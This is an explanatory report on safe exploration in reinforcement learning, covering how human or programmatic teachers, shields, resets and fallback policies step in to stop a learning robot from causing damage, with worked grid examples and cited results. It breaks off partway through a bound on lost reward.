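# Teacher-advised reinforcement learning: supervisors that step in only to prevent damage

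## How a learner, a teacher and an intervention fit together

Teacher-advised reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error while a teacher watches over it or stands by to help. The teacher may be a person, a program or another trained agent. In the schemes covered here, the teacher lets the learner make ordinary mistakes and overrides it only when its next action would cause damage, meaning an outcome that is unacceptable even during training, such as a wrecked robot or an injured bystander. Engineers want such schemes because some machines have to learn on real equipment and among real people, where some mistakes can't be undone.

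### Learning by trial and error

A wheeled robot might have to learn to cross a room to a door in the far wall. The floor is a grid, and an open stairwell lies right beside the shortest route. The state is the square the robot is on, and its actions are to move north, south, east or west. After each move the robot receives a numerical reward, such as −1 for every move and +20 for reaching the door. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the robot's task is to find the policy that collects the most total reward.

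Many methods do this by estimating action values. The action value of a move is the total future reward the robot can expect if it makes that move now and follows its policy afterwards. If the route past the stairwell takes six moves and the detour takes ten, the first step of the short route is worth 20 − 6 = 14 and the first step of the detour 20 − 10 = 10. A new robot knows neither number. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, keeps a table of guesses and corrects one entry after each move:

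$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the old square, $a$ the move, $r$ the reward and $s'$ the new square; $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $\gamma$, at most 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The bracket is the difference between the value predicted for the move beforehand and the value predicted once its result is known.

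To fill the table, the robot must explore by trying moves that do not currently look best. A common method is to take a random action with some small probability, say 10%, and the best-looking action otherwise. With four directions to choose from, a robot on the square beside the stairwell then has a 2.5% chance of rolling over the edge on each visit, however well it has learned the route. Over 100 visits, its chance of falling at least once is about 92%.

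The correction in Q-learning uses the best next move in the table, whether or not the robot goes on to make it. The robot can therefore learn from moves that someone else, such as a teacher, chose, which is called off-policy learning. An on-policy method such as Sarsa uses the next move that actually happens, so it estimates how well the robot does under its current behaviour, including the teacher's interventions. If a teacher always turns a Sarsa robot away from the stairs, the robot will come to rate the edge as a good place to be.

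### Why trial and error cannot prevent the first fall

Less random exploration would make the fall rarer, but the table entry for "south from the edge" would still change only after the robot had gone south from the edge. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) describe this problem in model-free learners, which estimate values directly without building a model of their surroundings. Such a learner will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the result. A large penalty at the foot of the stairs therefore cannot prevent the first fall, and it may not prevent all later ones. When Saunders and colleagues penalised learners in Atari video games for certain forbidden outcomes but did not block them, the learners never quite stopped causing those outcomes. In Pong, the learner kept forgetting that the forbidden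 outcome was bad and had to cause it again from time to time to relearn this.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the difficulty to a two-action problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the learner has tried neither.

Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, and consider two worlds that differ only in which action leads where. Before its first move, the learner has seen the same things in both worlds, so it picks action 1 with the same probability $p$ in both. It therefore lands in Hell with probability $1-p$ in one world and $p$ in the other, and at least one of these is a half or more. Over $T$ steps, in at least one of the worlds, its expected loss is at least $T/2$ compared with a learner that knew which action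 led to Heaven. Nothing it learns afterwards can recover that loss. Adding a third action that leaves everything unchanged would not solve the problem, because a learner that always plays safe never reaches Heaven.

Most theorists avoid the problem by assuming that a learner can eventually recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observed that nearly all guarantees about exploration assume ergodicity, which means that some policy can take the learner from any state to any other. Their counterexample is a robot helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash on its own, and they add that most physical systems would break before they had explored to any useful degree.

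A theoretical result suggests that better exploration algorithms will not remove the danger. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies learners whose performance, in any environment a computer could simulate, eventually approaches the best still possible from their current situation. Such a learner has to keep trying everything, and the paper proves that any given event will then either happen or pass permanently out of the learner's reach. If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried. The proof assumes that the environment never offers near-maximal reward permanently, and it applies to learners that can rule out no computable environment in advance, which are far more general than a room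 robot.

Plaut and colleagues group the ways to deal with irreversible errors by what they assume. The first approach assumes that errors are recoverable, for instance because someone carries the robot back to its starting square after every attempt. One version only changes the scoring. It compares the learner with the best that anyone could do from its current position, so a robot stuck at the foot of the stairs gets a full score for staying there. The second approach gives the learner prior knowledge, such as a list of forbidden actions or a policy known to be safe. Moldovan and Abbeel use a version of this approach, in which the learner starts with a prior belief about how its surroundings behave and explores only with policies that would let it return home with at least a chosen probability. The third approach lets the learner draw on outside help. Plaut and colleagues use this one and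 prove that, under certain assumptions, a learner can approach its teacher's level of reward while asking for help less and less often.

For a robot in an empty room, the best approach is probably to train it in a simulator first, where falls do no damage. But Saunders and colleagues argue that simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people. The case for a teacher is therefore strongest when a task is hard to simulate accurately.

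### Advice and intervention

A teacher can help a robot by advising it or by intervening. Advice is an action suggested for the current state, such as going around the left side of the table because it is quicker. An intervention is a step at which the teacher stops the robot's proposed action or substitutes another, such as stopping the wheels at the top of the stairs. In both cases the teacher's action may replace the robot's, but success is measured differently. Good advice makes the robot learn faster, but advice the robot can ignore cannot guarantee that it avoids damage. An intervention succeeds if the robot does not fall, even if it learns nothing from the intervention.

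Much of the literature on teachers is about speeding up learning. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the teacher-student framework as a way to accelerate a novice's learning, and papers in that line of work mostly report rewards. In robotics, teachers both speed up learning and prevent damage. In *PAKT* (2026), a method for teaching robots partly by moving the arm by hand, the operator takes over when behaviour is unsafe or merely suboptimal. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found three main situations in which people needed to step in during training with HIL-SERL, a system that lets a person take the controls of a learning robot: the arm hovers around one spot, the arm keeps moving away from its target because of a wrong value estimate, or an obstacle threatens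 a collision or a jam. Only the last has much to do with damage, so a published intervention rate from such a system doesn't measure how often the robot was in danger.

Either the teacher or the learner can start the exchange. A teacher that decides when to step in can use its own knowledge of the stairs, but it has to keep watching. If the learner asks for help instead, for example when a situation seems unfamiliar, the teacher can look away, but the learner has to recognise the edge as a place to ask about. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) compared the two approaches in the game Pac-Man. The best rule for a watching teacher was to correct wrong moves in states where a wrong move would matter a lot. With it, the learner averaged about 3,056 points after 200 games, against 2,688 with the next best rule of either kind. They attributed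 the gap to the teacher's knowledge of which states mattered, which the learner did not yet have. The study measured score rather than damage, but the same reason applies on the stairs, because a robot that has never seen stairs needs the most help and may not know to ask for it.

### Stepping in rarely and watching rarely

Suppose the robot makes 10,000 moves, one per second, and the teacher stops it 20 times, taking five seconds each time. The teacher spends less than two minutes intervening but nearly three hours watching. A report that the teacher "intervened on 0.2% of steps" would be true but would leave out almost all of the teacher's time.

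In the Atari study, a person watched every frame for the first four and a half hours of training to block the few actions that counted as catastrophic. Amir and colleagues found that giving advice more selectively can require the teacher to watch for longer. Their teacher had an advice budget, a fixed number of times it could advise, and it had to watch until the budget ran out. Correcting every wrong move from the start used up the budget in about 10 games, while the more selective rule that produced the best scores took 90.

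The same authors point out that the burden of supervising a learner depends on the setting. Someone in a self-driving car is there for the whole journey anyway, so the length of the training period hardly matters, but each stretch of road that demands attention does. An expert who comes to a laboratory to train a robot, by contrast, wants the training to finish quickly.

The usual standard of comparison is constant oversight, which means oversight at every step and takes one of three forms:

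- Watching every action. The robot moves unless the teacher stops it, so a moment's inattention can let it go down the stairs.
- Approving every action. The robot waits for a yes before each move. If the teacher looks away the robot merely stands still, but it learns at the speed of the teacher's replies.
- Choosing every action. The teacher drives and the robot only records. It never tries a move of its own.

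A teacher that steps in only to prevent damage, but must see every move to know when to do so, is still exercising constant oversight in the first of these forms. This preserves the learner's valuable freedom to experiment but saves the teacher very little time.

### From the first teachers to the 2015 complaint

The idea of a program that learns from outside advice goes back to John McCarthy in 1959. An early example in reinforcement learning is *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Clouse and Utgoff, 1992), which added a simple interface through which a person monitored the learner and supplied an action whenever they thought it necessary. The learner treated that action as correct for the state and otherwise followed its own developing policy. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996), the observer instead wrote suggestions in a small programming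 language at any point in training. The system built these instructions into the network that estimated the learner's action values, and later experience could refine them. Maclin and Shavlik measured success as a gain in expected reward. Neither design defined damage.

Two decades later, García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divided the field by what each method changes. Some methods change the criterion the learner optimises, for example by maximising the worst case instead of the average. Others keep the criterion and change how the learner explores, using either a measure of risk or outside knowledge. Outside knowledge can be information supplied before learning begins, a set of demonstrations from which the learner derives a policy, or a teacher's advice during learning. They divided the advice methods into those in which the learner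 asks for advice, those in which the teacher decides when to give it, and a remainder in which control is shared or unclear. The schemes in this report belong mainly to the second group, though some borrow from the first.

García and Fernández made two complaints about relying on a teacher to decide when to step in. The teacher acted on a feeling that the learner needed help, with "no metric or rule" for the best time to give it. Constantly monitoring the learner might also take too much time or money to be practical.

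The second complaint still applies. Liu and colleagues describe human supervisors of robot training as a bottleneck because they tire, react at uneven speeds and cost money by the hour. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *UniIntervene++* that systems in which people correct a learning robot still need a skilled operator to monitor training continuously. Their system uses software to make most of the corrections, and across five tasks with a real robot arm it cut the average rate of human intervention from 54% under HIL-SERL to under 1%. But that rate counts only human takeovers, not time spent monitoring, and someone must still be present to use the human override that remains as a safety backstop.

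A teacher that steps in to prevent damage needs a test it can apply to a state and a proposed action. Writing that test requires first deciding which outcomes count as damage and what the robot should do instead.

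## Defining the damage and preparing a safe alternative

### Which outcomes count as damage

A robot that takes the long way round a stairwell has only made a poor choice, while one that rolls into it has done damage. Saunders and colleagues let the teacher decide which actions count as damage, and call those actions catastrophic. In their example, a learning car may drive too slowly but must never hit a pedestrian. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the term for actions that are orders of magnitude worse than ordinary mistakes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) uses it for any irreparable harm.

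These definitions classify everyday cases differently. A scratch on the door frame is strictly irreparable, but nobody would stop the robot to prevent it. A laboratory with one robot and a deadline may find a snapped axle unacceptable even though it can be repaired. Whoever will have to deal with the damage should probably write the list, and it should name outcomes, such as a wheel going over the top step.

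The teacher then has to work out which actions lead to those outcomes, and it is easy to include too few. Suppose the floor beside the stairwell is polished, and a robot moving along the edge has a 10% chance of slipping sideways into the stairwell on each move. If the short route includes three such moves, the robot will fall on about 27% of its trips, even if the teacher blocks every attempt to move south from the edge.

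Defining damage too broadly stifles learning. If the teacher forbids every square within two of the stairwell, and the only way to the door passes through one of them, the robot will never reach the door. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) gives the extreme case of a car whose safety test is so cautious that it stays at the side of the road forever. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations that varied how close to the limit a system could come before a fallback policy took over. Early takeovers made the learner more conservative, while late ones allowed bolder exploration but led to more violations.

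### When a last-moment stop comes too late

Saunders and colleagues call damage "locally avoidable" if the agent can still prevent it just before it happens, as when a robot approaching the stairs can stop on the last square. They chose only outcomes of this kind for their Atari experiments, so the person watching needed no skill at the games. In Pong, the paddle could always move up just before it entered the forbidden strip at the bottom of the screen. Losing a point in Pong is often not locally avoidable, because the ball is already out of reach just before it passes the paddle and the decisive error came hundreds of frames earlier.

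Momentum creates the same problem on the floor, as Abel and colleagues point out with the example of a car going too fast to brake in time. Suppose the robot can build up speed, measured in squares per move, and that braking lowers its speed by one before each move. From speed $v$ it needs

$$(v-1)+(v-2)+\dots+1=\frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

clear squares to stop. Now let it travel at speed 2 with five clear squares ahead, and accelerate to 3. It covers three squares and has two left, but it needs three. Braking as hard as it can, it covers two squares, then one more, and goes over the edge. A teacher that checks only whether the next move ends in the stairwell would approve the acceleration and the first braking move, and would then find that no action could help. The fatal choice came two moves before the fall.

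The remedy is to work backwards from the damage. Krasowski and colleagues count an action as safe only if every state it might lead to is safe and has at least one safe action available. A learner that starts in a safe state and takes only safe actions therefore always has another safe action available. This test blocks the acceleration. It may reject some harmless actions, but it must never allow a damaging one, which requires a model of the robot's motion that covers everything relevant to safety.

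Even when a last-moment stop works, the learner may oscillate along the edge of the safe region, or get stuck there and never finish its task, as Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) note in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*. Their program checks the learner's intended behaviour several steps ahead. If the check fails, the program copies the learner's action values, uses a model to simulate what would happen with the safety check switched on, and picks the action that then looks best. In grid worlds, looking only a few steps ahead could be enough to find the best path. The safety guarantee still depends on a fallback policy that the method assumes is already available.

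Human teachers also need time to react. In the Pong experiment, the person took 0.8 seconds on average to process each observation, so the researchers slowed the game down. Slowing a task down can make learning impractically slow, and some physical tasks are fast by nature.

Driving research gives an idea of how long a supervisor might take to step in. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed how long drivers take to resume control when an automated car asks them to. The mean was 1.14 seconds in 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers and 2.72 seconds in a separate analysis of 520 cases from the literature. In that second analysis, the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take far longer than average, so a design based on the mean leaves them too little time. Someone supervising a robot may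 be quicker than these drivers because they are already paying attention, or slower because no alarm prompts them.

With reaction time $t$, speed $v$ and braking deceleration $b$, a robot travels $vt+v^2/2b$ before it stops. At half a metre per second, with braking of 1 m/s², it travels about 1.5 metres if a teacher takes 2.72 seconds to react, and less than 20 centimetres if a program reacts in 0.1 seconds.

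Even a short delay in a teacher's intervention can make a collision more likely. In simulator tests of *RoG-DAgger* (2026), a method for training driving software, delaying an expert's takeover by 0.3 seconds raised the rate of collisions with the road user who had triggered the takeover from 11.1% to 28.0%. Both rates cover situations in which the simulation had found a workable correction. Taking over earlier than the default brought no clear improvement, so a teacher may gain little by intervening long before it has to.

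### Replacing, removing or adjusting the action

When the teacher steps in, the robot needs a safe action to replace the one it proposed. The easiest option to build is a fixed replacement, such as always braking. Engineers can check one action thoroughly, but it may not be safe everywhere. For example, stopping the motors is safe for a wheeled robot on a level floor but not for a drone in the air. A fallback policy, which picks a safe action to suit the state, can handle the drone and can keep control until the danger has passed, but engineers have to design and test it first.

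The teacher can also block the action and let the learner choose again. In the protocol of Abel and colleagues, the teacher then tells the learner that it is still in the same state and gives it a large penalty. In their grid of lava pits, the reward for reaching the goal is +1 and the penalty is at least 200. The learner receives no sign that anyone has intervened, so the protocol works with any learning algorithm. However, it assumes that the environment doesn't change while the learner chooses again, which is true of a grid but not of a fast-moving robot.

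A teacher that removes actions could remove the best one. Abel and colleagues show how a teacher with imperfect knowledge can avoid this. Suppose the teacher's estimates of the action values are never wrong by more than $\beta$, and it removes every action whose estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the highest estimate in that state. The best action is always kept, because its own estimate is at most $\beta$ too low and no other estimate can exceed the best action's true value by more than $\beta$. The true value of any other action that is kept is at most $4\beta$ below that of the best action, because the cut-off allows a gap of $2\beta$ between the estimates and the error in each of the two estimates can add up to $\beta$.

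For the robot, the first step of the short route is worth 14 and the first step of the detour 10. If a fall is worth −100 and $\beta$ is 3, the teacher might estimate the two steps at 11 and 13, in the wrong order, but a cut-off of $2\beta$ would keep both and remove the fall. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the same rule would also remove the detour, which is merely slower. A teacher that intervenes only to prevent damage should therefore use a cut-off wider than $2\beta$, and this wider cut-off still preserves the best action.

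Abel and colleagues state the $4\beta$ limit for the learner's whole policy, but their proof covers only one action at a time, so the guarantee is weaker than stated. Losses of up to $4\beta$ at every step could add up to $4\beta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

A test of the protocol used Catcher, a simplified Pong, with a program blocking any action that would take the paddle over a speed limit. After 400,000 actions, an unprotected learner had almost caught up with the protected one in average performance, but its total return was about five times worse. The interventions did not visibly slow the protected learner's progress.

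If actions are continuous, the teacher can project the learner's choice onto the nearest safe one. For example, if a robot proposes to steer 30 degrees towards the stairs and anything over 12 is unsafe, the teacher makes it steer 12. Projection changes the learner's choice as little as possible, but it keeps the learner at the edge of what is safe, and it makes little sense when the choice is between north, south, east and west. For short lists of actions like this, masking is often easier. The teacher rules out the unsafe actions before the learner chooses, but has to check every action, including those the learner would never have proposed.

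Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. All three methods prevented every violation, while unprotected learners kept committing them even after their performance levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. Projection needed a fallback because small numerical errors could leave its calculation without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues recommend projection mainly to engineers who already have the necessary equations, and they found masking easy to use and effective when actions are discrete. Both tasks involve keeping something stable, so the ranking may not hold for a robot that has to travel somewhere.

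### Computing the safe actions from a model

A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions, and engineers can compute one from a model of the environment before training starts. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a tool that connects such shields to standard reinforcement-learning software. The engineer supplies a model, the outcome to avoid and a risk threshold. For every state $s$ and action $a$, the tool calculates

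$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;p_{\min}(s')$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that the action leads to state $s'$, and $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest chance of damage that any policy could achieve from there. The shield either masks actions above the threshold or replaces them after the learner has chosen. The replacement can be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action with the highest action value. If every action is above the threshold, the mask leaves only the least risky.

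On the polished floor, each move along the edge has a calculated risk of 10% if the robot then acts as safely as possible and steps away from the edge. A 5% threshold blocks the short route, but a 15% threshold allows it. With the 15% threshold, the robot falls on 27% of its trips, because it keeps moving along the edge and the threshold limits only the risk of each move, not the total risk of the trip.

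Pranger and Könighofer tried shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% in a grid where slippery tiles lay near lava and the learner had a 10% chance of slipping. With either shield, the learner earned high rewards early and had few accidents. Without one, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training. Their software generated the model directly from the grid, so the two were sure to match. For a real room, an engineer has to write the model and may get it wrong. The software also has to represent every state explicitly, which restricts it to small problems.

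### Resetting the learner

A teacher can also wait until the learner is in a dangerous state and then move it to a safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) gives an automated teacher a library of such resets. Each reset has a set of trigger states and a rule for where the learner goes next. The teacher doesn't need to know how to do the task, what earns reward or how the environment works.

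The engineer who designs the resets needs some local knowledge, because the trigger states must include every damaging state and every state from which a single action could lead to one. On the polished floor, every square along the edge would have to be a trigger.

One test used Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with lakes to avoid. Learners that were sent back to the start whenever they came next to a lake did not explore enough to reach the goal. Turchetta and colleagues attribute this to the number of states that triggered the reset, but its severity must also matter, because learners did find the goal under a gentler reset with the same triggers. The gentler reset moved them back one step, and occasional use of it was tolerated. Learners trained only with this reset stopped improving early, because it let them recover from mistakes that would have been final without it. The best teacher began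 with the gentle reset and later switched to the severe one, a sequence it had found by training 30 earlier learners.

In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad surrounded by rough ground, learners with an optimised teacher failed an average of 1.6 times during training, compared with 1,228.8 times for learners without one. When later tested without the teacher, they landed successfully 88.4% of the time, compared with 90.1% for those that had trained without help. The teacher's resets moved the craft to a safe state and set its speed to zero, which is possible only in a simulation.

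### Blending the learner's action with a safe one

Cao and colleagues avoid sudden handovers by mixing the learner's action with that of a fallback policy:

$$\tilde a=(1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{learner}}+\lambda\,a_{\text{safe}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{e^{p(1-\Delta)}-1}{e^{p}-1}$$

The safety margin $\Delta$ falls from 1 well inside the safe region to 0 at its boundary, where the fallback policy has full control. The parameter $p$, which the system learns during training, sets how late the fallback policy takes over. Halfway to the boundary, the fallback action has a weight of 38% if $p$ is 1 and 8% if $p$ is 5. Random exploration shrinks as this weight grows toward the boundary.

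They compared this system, AutoSafe, with other methods on four simulated tasks. Each cell gives the average return, then the average number of violations, over five runs.

| Method | Cart-pole | Glucose control | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 478.6 / 74.4 | −155.0 / 24.4 | 0.6 / 2,437.2 | 601.5 / 1,895.6 |
| Abrupt switch to fallback | 384.5 / 0 | −124.0 / 0 | 17.5 / 50.0 | 1,880.5 / 0.2 |
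| Projection | 448.2 / 43.8 | −143.4 / 13.4 | 132.4 / 876.6 | 12.9 / 17,502.0 |
| Blending (AutoSafe) | 477.7 / 0 | −131.2 / 0 | 740.8 / 0 | 2,015.2 / 0 |

Blending had no violations on any task, but its advantage over an abrupt switch was large only on the quadrotor. The abrupt switch did slightly better at glucose control, and on the four-legged robot the difference in returns was small compared with the variation between runs. Projection did badly here but had no violations in Krasowski and colleagues' comparison, where all the methods used the same verified set of safe states. The quality of the safety test probably matters more than the form of the intervention.

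AutoSafe also learned on a real cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, at 50 control decisions a second. Like an abrupt switch from the learner to a fallback policy, it needs engineers to have built the fallback policy from a model. It also needs actions that make sense when averaged. If the learner steers left around a chair and the fallback policy steers right, an even mixture of the two drives into the chair.

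### A checklist for the robot by the stairs

Before the robot makes its first move, its engineers should be able to answer these questions:

1. What counts as damage? A wheel going over the top step, or the robot striking a person. Bumping into the table, dawdling and taking the detour are poor results, and the teacher allows them.
2. Which actions can cause it? Driving south from the edge and, on the polished floor, any move along the edge.
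3. Can a last-moment stop avert it? At half a metre per second, a program with a distance sensor can stop the robot within 20 centimetres. A person may need 1.5 metres or more, so without the program the robot has to slow down well before the stairs.
4. What does the robot do instead? It brakes, which is safe on a level floor. With only four directions to check, masking would also work.
5. Does the safe alternative work? The engineers board over the stairwell and test the brakes at full speed on the polished floor.
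6. Can the robot still do its job? It can reach the door by the ten-move detour, which costs four points more than the short route.

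## Judging an action by the risk it adds

The room robot's engineers have decided what counts as damage and built a fallback policy that brakes, but their teacher still needs a rule for when to intervene. Most such rules start from the estimated probability that damage will follow if the robot takes the proposed action.

### A limit on the risk of each action

Under the simplest rule, a fallback policy takes over whenever the estimated risk of the learner's action is above a set limit. *Bresa* (2025), a method for robots that work in contact with objects, uses this rule as its baseline.

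With an accurate model, a program can calculate the risk before training starts, as the shields of Pranger and Könighofer do. Without one, the program has to learn the risk from experience, much as Q-learning learns rewards. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, train a network to predict the risk $D(s,a)$ by moving its estimate towards the target

$$y=c+(1-c)\,\gamma\,D(s',a')$$

where $c$ is 1 if damage happens at this step and 0 if it doesn't, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a certain run-up to the stairs always ends in a fall. The estimate for the last move approaches 1, the estimate for the move before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. The warning spreads backwards from the fall, which is what a robot with momentum needs, since its fatal choice may come two moves early.

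The risk of an action also depends on who controls the robot afterwards. Rolling slowly up to the edge is fairly safe if the brakes come on next, but much less safe if the learner keeps driving. *DUGM-R* (2026), a navigation method, measures the risk of continuing with the robot's own policy, which it freezes before collecting 50,000 episodes to learn from. If the policy were still being trained, it would keep changing and the estimate would soon be out of date. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) measures risk assuming that a fallback policy takes over after the action. This seems better for a teacher that can always step in at the next move, because it measures whether the teacher could still save the robot then.

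As on the polished floor, a limit on each move doesn't limit the total risk of a trip. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore choose per-move limits that add up to the total risk the engineers will accept. If a trip lasts ten moves and they accept a 5% risk per trip, each move gets a limit of 0.5%. If the robot never stops running, the limits have to keep shrinking, for example by half at each move.

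Very low limits can keep the learner from ever controlling the robot. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), a limit of 0.01% per step on a simulated hopping robot made the shield intervene at every step. The robot stayed safe and collected the full reward for staying healthy. The paper attributes much of this constant intervention to the fallback controller. If the fallback can recover from only a few situations, few actions leave the robot in one of them. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) reports a similar trade-off, in which low limits prevented every violation but the learner explored very little of its surroundings.

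### Comparing the action with the fallback policy

A high risk is a good reason to step in only if stepping in would lower it. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, built a rule on this idea. Their algorithm, SAILR, steps in when

$$D(s,a)-D(s,\mu)>\eta$$

where $\mu$ is the fallback policy, $D(s,\mu)$ is the risk if the fallback policy acts now, and $\eta$ is a threshold. Both risks assume that the fallback policy stays in control from the next step on. Researchers call such a difference an advantage, although here a large one is bad news.

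The two rules agree in most states. The table compares them in three states, with a risk limit of 0.10 and an advantage threshold of 0.05.

| Situation | Fallback's risk | Proposed action's risk | Added risk | Risk limit | Advantage rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | Allow | Allow |
| At the edge, heading south | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.28 | Step in | Step in |
| Already sliding towards the stairs | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 | Step in | Allow |

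When the robot is already sliding, braking lowers the risk only from 62% to 60%. Wagener and colleagues argue that the teacher should leave the learner free to explore where the fallback policy doesn't help, and that rules based on risk alone can be too conservative there. The learner might even discover how to steer out of the slide. But reducing the chance of a wrecked robot by two percentage points may still be worthwhile, particularly if intervening has no drawbacks. A person in charge would also want to know that the robot is sliding, so a sensible design would sound an alarm based on total risk even if it intervenes based on added risk.

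The advantage rule also has a weakness, because it measures each action against the robot's current situation. Suppose every move adds 0.04 to the risk. Ignoring the discount, the fallback policy's risk climbs on average from 0.01 to 0.05, 0.09, 0.13 and so on. No single move adds more than the threshold of 0.05, but after ten moves the risk is 0.41. The risk limit would have stopped the third move. Setting $\eta$ to zero prevents this drift, and Wagener and colleagues show that with exact estimates the supervised learner is then at least as safe overall as the fallback policy. However, the teacher then blocks every action that is even slightly riskier than braking.

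Another way to control the total is to track it during the episode. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) adds the penalties the robot has already incurred in an episode to a pessimistic estimate of those it will incur if it takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback policy. When the sum reaches a set limit, the fallback policy takes over. The method was tested on a real remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second and had to steer around three tyres. Over five runs, the learner roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the limit throughout. In five simulated tasks where the starting policy came from a slightly wrong simulator, the method also stayed within its limits and did at least as well as every other tested method that did so, including SAILR.

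A running total of damage suits harm that accumulates, such as knocks and wear, but does little to prevent a single fall. The total stays at zero until the robot falls, so three successive moves that each carry a 10% risk of falling would all pass a budget of 0.15, even though their combined risk exceeds it.

### How good the risk estimate has to be

SAILR does not need the fallback policy's exact risk. Wagener and colleagues define an admissible rule as one whose estimate lies between 0 and $\gamma$ and satisfies, in every safe state and for every action,

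$$D(s,a)+\sigma\;\ge\;c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(s',\mu)\big]$$

with $\sigma=0$. The right-hand side is the risk as it looks one step later, on average. If a move has an estimated risk of 0.02 but leads to states where the fallback policy's estimated risk averages 0.05, the estimate was too optimistic, and the inequality holds only with a slack $\sigma$ of about 0.03. The paper calls such a rule $\sigma$-admissible.

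An admissible estimate is never lower than the fallback policy's true risk. A $\sigma$-admissible one can be too low by as much as $\sigma/(1-\gamma)$. There are several ways to build one:

- Use the true risk of an existing fallback policy, which needs no slack.
- Take the lowest estimate among several fallback policies and act on it. The slack is then no worse than that of the worst of them.
- Look ahead with a model. Each step of planning multiplies the slack by $\gamma$, so at a discount factor of 0.99 even 16 steps reduce it by only about 15%.
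- Approximate any of these. An error of up to $\delta$ adds $(1+\gamma)\delta$ to the slack, or nearly twice the error.

### Ending the episode when the teacher steps in

The learner in SAILR trains on a substitute problem that is identical to the real one until the teacher steps in. The learner then receives a penalty and the episode ends in its training data, while the brakes stop the physical robot. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can be applied to this problem, and the best policy for it never triggers an intervention, so the learner should still behave safely once the teacher is gone.

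This works only if the teacher allows at least one action in every state. The advantage rule always does, because the action with the lowest estimated risk cannot be riskier than the fallback policy's action. A plain risk limit may block every action, since all the actions available to the sliding robot, for example, could have a risk above 0.10.

Wagener and colleagues show the consequence in a small example. A learner can take a safe route worth 0, or a step that earns 1 and leads to a state where the teacher blocks every action. With a penalty of −1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the step is worth $1-0.99=0.01$, so the learner always takes it and triggers the intervention. Without the teacher, the same choice leads to damage. A harsher penalty would fix this case, but in a longer chain of states the discount shrinks the penalty again, and very large penalties make learning unstable.

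### What SAILR guarantees

With a penalty of −1, the guarantee for safety after the teacher has gone is

$$\text{risk}(\text{learner})\;\le\;D(\text{start},\mu)+\frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how far the learner falls short of the best possible score on the substitute problem. The learner is nearly as safe as the fallback policy if the threshold, the slack and $\varepsilon$ are all small. While the teacher is present, the same limit holds without $\varepsilon$, however bad the learner is. The fallback policy only has to be safe from where the robot starts, not from every state it might reach.

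Dividing the threshold by $1-\gamma$ weakens the bound. At a discount factor of 0.99, this multiplies the threshold by 100, because each of the roughly 100 steps that count may add a little risk. A threshold of 0.01 adds $0.01/0.01=1$ to the bound, which makes it uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The threshold of 0.05 in the three-state example adds 5. A threshold of 0.0005 adds 0.05, which might be acceptable. A tighter inequality inside the proof helps only a little. With a threshold of 0.01, exact estimates and a fallback policy that never fails, it still allows a 50% risk of damage while the teacher is present.

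Safety also has a price in reward:

$$\text{reward lost}\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P+\varepsilon$$

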